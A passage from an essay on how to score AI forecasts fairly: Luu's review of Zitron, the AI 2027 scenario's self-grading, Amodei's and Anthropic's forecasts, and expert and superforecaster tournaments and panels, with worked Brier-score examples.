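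The figures are strong evidence against Zitron's picture of these companies in 2024. But "dying" has no deadline, and Luu admits that someone could say Meta is dying and just hasn't died yet, though he thinks that would miss the spirit of the remark. The statement about Meta would not qualify for the list under the rule that a forecast needs a definite event. It is better treated as a mistaken description of Meta at the time.

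Zitron's statement about Gemini, Google's AI model, is much easier to score. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users was "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron gave no probability, but the exact number hardly matters, because he scores 0.81 if he meant that Google had a 10% chance of reaching 500 million and nearly 1 if he meant 0.1%. Luu argues that people should almost never be wrong when they sound this certain, so even one such miss is a sign of serious overconfidence.

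The two statements also conflict, as another critic pointed out to Luu. If Google was desperate enough to put AI into all its products, it could easily have given Gemini as many users as it liked. A critic who looked only at outcomes would miss this kind of inconsistency.

Luu concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything". He calls his results "the complete list" but puts them under the heading "Some Zitron predictions". He says that most of the other predictions he saw were impossible to test or would resolve later. He also says he did not try to catalogue false statements about the past or present, such as Zitron's claim in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". Leaving out such statements is correct because they are not forecasts, and it probably made Zitron look better. Anyone repeating the exercise would need to know which posts,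 talks and interviews Luu searched.

Luu also describes how Zitron's defenders respond to criticism. With a well-made list of Zitron's forecasts, a critic could answer most of them. Some say that the critic has ignored some other point of Zitron's, but that objection is much weaker if the critic took every forecast from a fixed source instead of choosing which to include. Others deny that Zitron ever said that AI models could not improve further, which can be checked against his exact words and their date. Some say he is only early, which can be checked against the forecast's deadline. Others ask about the people who exaggerated AI's progress. Luu can answer them because he reviewed the futurists too, and he adds that their errors don't make Zitron any less wrong.

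In that earlier review, Luu chose whom to score in a better way, taking forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and using predictions old enough to check. Because someone else had made the list, he could not fill it with people he already knew to be wrong. He chose Zitron himself, which does no harm if the question is only how well Zitron forecasts, but would matter a great deal if someone used the result to judge skeptics.

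### What each case supports

| | Garfinkel on Yudkowsky | Luu on Zitron |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing him | Many readers deferred to him | He was the most widely cited skeptic Luu had seen |
| Choice of statements | Unflattering examples that came to mind | Predictions that Luu found and could check |
| Age of the clear misses | More than 20 years when the post appeared | About two years or less |
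| Probabilities | None for the clear misses | None for the Gemini miss, but he sounded nearly certain |
| Verdict | "At best fairly mixed" | "Wrong on roughly everything" |

Garfinkel's post shows that Yudkowsky, when he was young, predicted dates for two technologies and got both wrong. It is a good answer to anyone who wants to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom because they think his forecasting record is outstanding. It doesn't show how often he has been right, or that other researchers forecast better, and it is weak evidence about his present estimate of the danger.

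Luu has the stronger case about his subject, Zitron. The misses are recent, so Zitron has not had decades to change, and they concern topics on which people still cite him. Readers have good reason to distrust his next confident claim about how many people will use an AI product or whether models will improve. Luu's review is weaker evidence about whether investors in AI will eventually lose their money, since a company can gain hundreds of millions of users and still be a bad investment. Many of the misses may also come from a single belief that AI doesn't improve, in which case they count for less than the same number of unrelated misses.

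Neither case supports a judgment about the forecaster's whole camp. Garfinkel puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and calls that "still extremely high". A reader who accepts his whole post would therefore move from Yudkowsky's estimate toward those of other worried researchers, and could remain very worried. Luu recommends a less famous critic of AI, who writes as whitequark, as someone who reasons soundly from premises Luu doesn't share. Zitron's incorrect forecasts are not evidence about whitequark's forecasts.

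Both men came under scrutiny because they were prominent, and prominent people may tend to be overconfident. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that the surest way to build a following is to take strong positions that "leave no room for doubt". If he is right, the best-known member of either camp will tend to be more certain than the others, and scoring only that person will make the camp look more overconfident than it is.

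## Scoring an organization

A critic can score an organization's forecasts with the same arithmetic as a person's, but first has to decide which forecasts are the organization's own. This takes some work for the AI Futures Project and Anthropic, because people often quote their official forecasts together with the personal forecasts of their founders and staff.

### Whose forecast it is

A forecast belongs to an organization if the organization published it in its own name, approved it through its usual procedure, or authorized the person who announced it to speak on its behalf. As with Hall's institute, it doesn't matter whether all the staff agreed.

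The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is an easy case because its forecasting record is clearly its own. The publishers end each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grade them in the following edition. They count 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Nobody can say whether 33 out of 69 is good, because the predictions have no probabilities attached and correctly predicting an unlikely event should count for more than predicting a likely one.

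Staff speak for themselves unless they say otherwise. A chief executive's forecasts are harder to classify, because she can commit the company but often answers interviewers without preparation or review. It seems best to put a forecast from an interview in the leader's record, and to add it to the organization's record only if the organization repeats it in its own documents. A company that profits from its leader's exaggerations and never corrects them deserves criticism, but that is a different fault from forecasting badly.

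Organizations also announce goals, which are easy to mistake for forecasts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI gave March 2028 as the company's date for automated AI research, but he called it an internal goal and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong". Ryan Greenblatt quotes him in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and finds it unclear how much of this was a prediction. If OpenAI misses the date, a critic can say it missed a target but not that it made an overconfident forecast.

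When authors leave an organization, they take their personal forecasting records with them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable account of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year later. While there, he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future, and the sequel he had promised did not appear. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

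OpenAI's score excludes the 2021 post and everything Kokotajlo has forecast since he left. The forecasts he made public while he was there may not be representative of what he believed. If he leaves the AI Futures Project, its publications will stay in its record but will be weaker evidence about its next forecast.

### The most likely year and the median year

The project published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Many people have treated it as a forecast that this would happen in 2027.

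The authors were describing the course of events they thought most likely. Statisticians call the most likely value the mode. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened, and it can be years later than the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her mode is 2027, but she gives the event only a 23% chance of happening by the end of that year. Her median falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

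If 2027 ends without the event, her 23% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.05. A critic who took "2027" to mean that she was 90% sure would give her a score of 0.81.

The details of a scenario are less likely still. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said they had tried to choose the most likely answer to the main questions but had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. He put the particular goals that the story's AIs acquire at maybe 10% or 20%. Even ten independent details that are each 70% likely have less than a 3% chance of all coming true, so a critic should score a scenario's items one at a time.

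AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague, lists errors in press coverage of their forecasts. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors were confident that AI would reach some milestone in 2027. Several outlets also compared the year the authors had previously considered most likely with a new median, which exaggerated how far they had changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

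The authors admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently, and readers will naturally take a year in a project's title as the predicted date. Critics also have reason to be wary of a forecaster who explains after every missed date that it was only the most likely one. Kokotajlo, though, can point to a statement from April 2025 that gives his median as 2028.

### Two authors with different medians

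Kokotajlo and Lifland have never agreed on when AGI will arrive. The same post lists their median forecasts going back to the years before they worked together.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 by December | About 2050, in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
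| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about when coding would be fully automated, a milestone called the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for it as 2029 and Lifland's as the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after that milestone, and Lifland about two.

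The project therefore has at least two records besides that of its joint scenario. If AGI arrives in 2032, Kokotajlo's latest median in the table will have been too early and Lifland's too late. Averaging the two gives a date around the end of 2032, which would look like an excellent forecast, although neither man made it. Several newspapers made the simpler mistake of attributing the forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's settings, as disclosed in a note on the page.

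### How the project graded itself

In the same February post, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. For each quantity, they estimated how fast it had moved compared with the scenario, so 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The 65% is therefore not the share of their predictions that came true.

Some quantities fell well short of the scenario's predictions, while others exceeded them. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average of such figures, so a forecaster who predicted half the actual pace on one question and far too fast a pace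 on another could average exactly 1.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors thought computing power was less informative than what AI can do, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66%. To their credit, they used the lower result as their headline, but they chose the method after the outcomes were known.

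METR, a research group, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The project shared a graph of how this length would grow, but the graph contained an error, which made the forecast harder to grade. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as the project's model implied for the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. A critic should score the graph, because that is what readers saw, and report the other figure as a correction.

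The scenario also forecast how much AI would speed up AI companies' own software research. After publication, a METR trial found that open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the authors decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the 17% grade on this item was so low mainly because of that revision, and less because of the rate of change. The author had been unsure how best to handle the revision.

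The authors graded the scenario's story as well as its numbers, and judged most of the story to be on pace. They had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was in front. They had also predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They left open how far the "MechaHitler" incident of 2025 counted, because users had partly prompted it, though an outsider might have called the prediction a miss.

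Later in 2026 the project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75% to update his own forecast. The new evaluation left out some old questions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so faster progress does not account for all of the rise from 65%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. He cites the 70–90% figure as evidence, so his verdict depends partly on the project's own estimate. As separate evidence, he notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

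None of this suggests that the authors graded dishonestly. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, which few forecasters do. But scores can depend heavily on the grader. Luu found 7% of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, while admirers found 86%. Somebody outside the project could regrade the spreadsheet, keeping all the original questions and starting values and choosing the averaging method beforehand.

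### What Amodei said about code

At a public event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs by describing a world in which AI writes 90% of the code. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

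The first forecast had a deadline of September 2025. The second can hardly fail, because he said "may", which is compatible with any outcome, though people often quote it as "will". He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was wrong. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary is poor evidence for exact figures, but these are so far below 90% that the imprecision hardly affects the conclusion.

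A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. Greenblatt examined this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), based partly on private conversations with employees. He estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code, the code that engineers add to a shared codebase, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had recently told the businessman Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he said "on many teams" and "not uniformly". An MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, attributed the first answer to the company and left out the qualification.

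Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, no longer wrote any code himself, while an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70–90% of the code across the company. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. Eight months after the deadline, the official figure was apparently still below 90%.

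Amodei judged the forecast himself early in 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, and he included Anthropic. He also called it "a very weak criterion", since 90% of the lines is much less than 90% of an engineer's work. He is right about that, but his forecast was still wrong by the deadline on either natural reading, and right only about some teams.

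Amodei was still much closer than anyone who expected little to change, because Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei's words implied a probability of about 65% by the deadline, which would score 0.42. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. The official figure for May 2026, the fourteenth month, suggests that Greenblatt's estimate may have been a little early too.

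The forecast belongs in Amodei's record. Anthropic published the 80% figure and is responsible for it, but the figure describes the present and isn't a forecast.

### What Anthropic told the government

Four days before Amodei's talk, Anthropic sent the White House science office its recommendations for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025). The document is on company letterhead, uses "we" throughout and has no named signatory, so its forecasts are clearly the company's.

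The forecasts concern "powerful AI", which Anthropic defined as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person working at a computer, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and machines. Anthropic gave more than one forecast of when this would arrive, and added another in its website summary of the submission. The table applies each forecast to an imaginary case in which powerful AI first appears in June 2028.

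| Wording | Where | Verdict if it appears in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Submission | Not clearly wrong, since "could" gives no probability |
| "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which "we expect" | Website summary | Wrong |
| "will be built during this Administration" | Submission | Right, since the administration's term ends in January 2029 |

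The summary attributes its version of the forecast to an essay by Amodei, but Greenblatt points out that the essay makes a weaker claim. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. At the event on 10 March he said two, three or maybe four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". Critics can therefore quote at least five versions from the company and its chief executive, and the boldest is the easiest to disprove.

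In late 2026 the first forecast window has only just opened, so none of these forecasts has failed. Greenblatt proposed a fair test for the boldest one: it was wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and in late 2025 he put his own at 6%. Anthropic would score 0.25 either way, while Greenblatt would score 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

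He called the forecast official because Anthropic had published it and Amodei leads the company, but he did not assume that the staff agreed. Apart from Amodei and Jack Clark, a cofounder, he knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon. If he is right, a failed forecast in 2027 would count against the company's official judgment and against Amodei and Clark, but not against the many employees who expected powerful AI later.

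Greenblatt also argues that people should trust Anthropic's precise written claims more than Amodei's spontaneous remarks, because more people check the written claims. That is sensible for technical reports, but the website summary is a counterexample. It was a written company statement, and it made both the submission and the essay sound more definite than they were. A critic should quote the full document and treat the summary as a separate statement by the same organization.

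### Two employees in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect, he added that AI developers themselves sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%.

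Neither statement is a forecast by Anthropic. Coxon was criticizing the company as he left it, and his best-known sentence is a claim about what other people believe, which only a survey of those people could test. Hubinger's statement is his own forecast, with a deadline in 2036 and a minimum probability.

The coverage mostly named the two men and didn't present their views as company policy. Prospect calls them "mere foot soldiers", and a Fortune headline said Amodei and "AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon" agreed that something terrifying could happen within months, which presents Amodei and Coxon as individuals with separate opinions. But Prospect also complains that reporters assumed the two men must know best because they make the technology. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic's staff expect a catastrophe, although two people's views are no evidence of what most of the staff think.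 Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", which is weaker than adopting it as his own.

### Naming the document, the signatories and the dissent

Anyone who attributes a forecast to an organization should name the document, say who signed it, and mention any internal disagreement they know of. "Anthropic predicted AGI by 2027" leaves out all three. A fair version would be that Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, in an unsigned summary of its March 2025 submission to the White House. It would also mention that the submission itself said only that this "could" happen, and that an outside researcher knew of just two people at the company who expected it so soon.

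Named authors on a company document share responsibility for it. Fortune (2026) credits *When AI builds itself* to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, so the document's claims count in their records as well as Anthropic's. A reporter citing *AI 2027* should give the scenario's date and add that, when it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If nobody outside the organization knows whether its staff agreed, the reporter can say that too.

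## Scoring a community through panels and surveys

A loose community has no official forecast, but a critic can ask a sample of its members the same question and wait for the outcome. In January 2023, the columnist who later wrote "They told us the translators would be finished by 2025" could have drawn two hundred names at random from a chosen population and asked each person for the probability that this would happen.

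### Fixing the membership before the outcome

The critic first needs a membership rule clear enough that a stranger applying it would arrive at the same list. Some rules are based on what people have done, such as publishing at a leading AI conference or signing a particular letter. Others are based on what people believe, such as that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

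Defining a community by its members' beliefs can make its score circular. If a critic defines "doomers" as people who expect human-level AI by 2027, and 2027 ends without it, all the doomers were wrong by definition. People who fear such AI but expect it in 2050 were never counted. The critic can avoid this by defining the group by one question and scoring it on another.

The critic should also write the list down before anyone knows the outcomes, and not change it afterwards. If a badly wrong forecast leads a skeptic to change sides and the critic moves him to the other list, that forecast disappears from the skeptics' record. Some people on the list won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. The critic can't fix that afterwards, but can publish the response rate.

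One number rarely describes a community well. The five people in an earlier example put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 5%, 30%, 45%, 48% and 95%. Their median is 45% and their mean is 44.6%. If such AI arrives in time, the mean forecast gets a Brier score of 0.307, but the members' own scores run from 0.0025 to 0.90 and average 0.394. The difference between 0.307 and 0.394 comes from their disagreement:

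average of the members' scores = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

The variance here is 0.087. The more the members disagree, the less a reader can infer about any one of them from the group's average. A report of a community's forecast should therefore give the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of answers) as well as the median.

### An archive with no place for hits

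A list of forecasts compiled afterwards can look like a survey of a community's forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website of dated forecasts about AI, started by Patrick Grady according to The Living Library. It has 37 records, the oldest from 1958.

Unlike most critics, Grady publishes his rules. Each entry needs a forecaster with a recognizable role in AI, a specific year or short window, and a traceable quotation. The forecast must also have failed, been retracted by its author, or still be open. Visitors can filter the entries by "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", but there is no status for a forecast that came true.

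Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a list, because it includes closed forecasts only if they failed. One open entry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. If he is right, Grady will have to add a status for correct forecasts or remove the entry. The archive also covers only forecasts that advanced AI will arrive or that AI will severely disrupt work or society. It therefore omits correct forecasts by people who expected a lot from AI and wrong forecasts by people who expected little, such as a claim that AI would not manage something by 2025.

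Some of the entries are also less damning than the word "falsified" suggests. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. If he meant 51%, his score is 0.26, about the same as for a 50% forecast. Hinton's entry quotes him as saying that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The reason given for marking this false is that the number of radiologists has grown, which is a different event from deep learning failing to outperform them.

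Grady writes in the archive's preface that its purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". The collection is useful evidence that eminent people have been giving early dates for decades, but a reader would also need the forecasts that came true to learn how often such people are wrong. The State of AI Report lists its correct forecasts alongside its misses.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

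The Forecasting Research Institute had a list of forecasters before the outcomes were known. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

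Two analysts decided which applicants counted as experts by reviewing their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to join such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

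Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, who said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Even among practiced forecasters, estimates depended heavily on which group answered. The same article reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 30% in the summer of 2022 on a very similar question about a global catastrophe, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%.

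By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

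But the experts were clearly more accurate on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each of four tests.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
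| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The questions were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected at almost everything. If that counts as one surprise, the results favor the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

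The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts on AI and on climate were different people, but both groups expected more progress in their technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

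Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. These 38 questions therefore give little reason to defer to either group.

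### What a correlation near zero can show

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. It divided people into quartiles by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The correlations are a better test of the two camps than the comparison in the table, because they use each person's own estimate of the risk, whatever group the person was in. The tournament grouped people as experts or superforecasters, not by camp. McCluskey was one of the more worried superforecasters, while half the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% or less. A reader who takes the experts' better AI forecasts as a win for "the doomers" is therefore confusing experts with doomers.

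The result undermines a popular kind of argument, since nobody can cite this tournament as evidence that worried people were more accurate than unworried people, or less.

It doesn't show that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.15 in either direction about one time in 20, so a smaller correlation is hard to distinguish from chance. Luck in the scores also weakens the observed correlation. If w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, as in partial pooling, the observed correlation will be about √w times the true one. For 38 independent questions and the spreads from the earlier geopolitical tournament, w is about 0.70, so a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.17. If the questions overlap enough to be equivalent to ten independent ones, it would appear as 0.12, too small to distinguish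 from chance. A true correlation of 0.5 would probably have been detectable in both cases.

Longer tournaments have the same problem. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated contestants with known levels of accuracy, and even 100 questions were too few for the scores to reflect the differences reliably.

A commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament report as also finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When two people give the same forecast, the outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster, however many such questions resolve.

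Even a clear correlation would not have shown whether accuracy over three years carries over to forecasts for 2100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described the field in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both very poor scores. If he hasn't, both groups will score almost zero.

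### Sorting people by how worried they are

The Institute's 2023 follow-up to the tournament did divide people by camp, into concerned and skeptical participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate selection rule for each. The eleven skeptics had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. The eleven concerned participants were people whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. The researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely.

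A written rule lets readers see whom it leaves out. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance, like the median AI expert in the tournament, is too worried to count as a skeptic and probably not worried enough to count as concerned. The public argument also leaves out people in the middle, since they rarely become examples of either side.

The rule for selecting concerned participants was less reliable because it relied on forecasts that others expected them to make, whereas skeptics qualified by forecasts they had already made. One concerned participant began at 4%, well under the threshold.

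| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, at the start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the skeptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned participants' lowest was 2.4%. The skeptics' highest starting estimate was 30 million times their lowest, while the two camps' starting medians differed by a factor of 250. Reporting only that "skeptics say 0.1%" leaves out both the range of views among skeptics and how close the two camps came to overlapping.

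Numbers as small as 0.0000001% may also depend on how the researcher asks. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for the risk of extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered estimates by about six orders of magnitude. One of the Institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the format probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. Nobody had yet tested that. A critic comparing two communities should at least check that both answered the same question in the same format.

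The camps disagreed less about other bad outcomes. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned 40%, that at least one of several disasters would happen in the next thousand years. These included extinction, a halving of the population because AI had the wrong goals, and very low human well-being. The camps disagreed far more about timing. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics gave 2450.

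Eleven people whom researchers chose for being thoughtful and cooperative can show why informed people disagree, but not what share of worried or unworried people hold any given view. Researchers would need a much larger and less selective sample to estimate that share.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed larger groups regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The researchers chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel represents influential opinion better than it represents the views of the average AI researcher.

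Because the researchers ask for quartiles, readers can see both kinds of uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues also split the total variation in forecasts, for the questions that allowed it, and found that 49% came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and 51% from disagreement between people. A critic who treats the median as the whole panel's view therefore ignores about half of the variation.

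The panel gives little support to some popular ways of grouping forecasters. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, and most rejected the dates of 2026 to 2029 that leaders of AI companies had given for human-level or superhuman AI.

The results of even a carefully designed question are easy to misreport. LEAP asked panelists which of three scenarios their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, best described AI progress. They expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" progress, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the figure as a forecast of what would happen, but comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised the wording after readers objected.

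A panel also shows whether a community changes its mind. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their answers from nine months earlier. Both groups now expected AI to have more impact by 2040, and superforecasters had moved about twice as far as experts. Comparing the same people matters because a panel's average can change just because worried members join or unworried ones leave.

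In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. Together these imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't pass 50% until later that decade, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" is inaccurate. The quartiles were also far apart, at 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, but in 2022 they had expected slower AI progress than the experts, so critics who describe superforecasters as AI skeptics should say which year they mean.

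Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts began to look outdated within weeks. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks about three and a half hours long with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

### Who is scoring whom

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd used LEAP forecasts to compare superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, because what they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

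His clearest example is FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert on LEAP had expected AI to reach 75% by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Murphy and colleagues had reported that 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by 2030, which was much closer than the median forecast.

Todd joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025, and he grades his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He forecast 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. He counts these two forecasts as far too slow and three others as within his stated range. He expected AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and thinks this may be too high.

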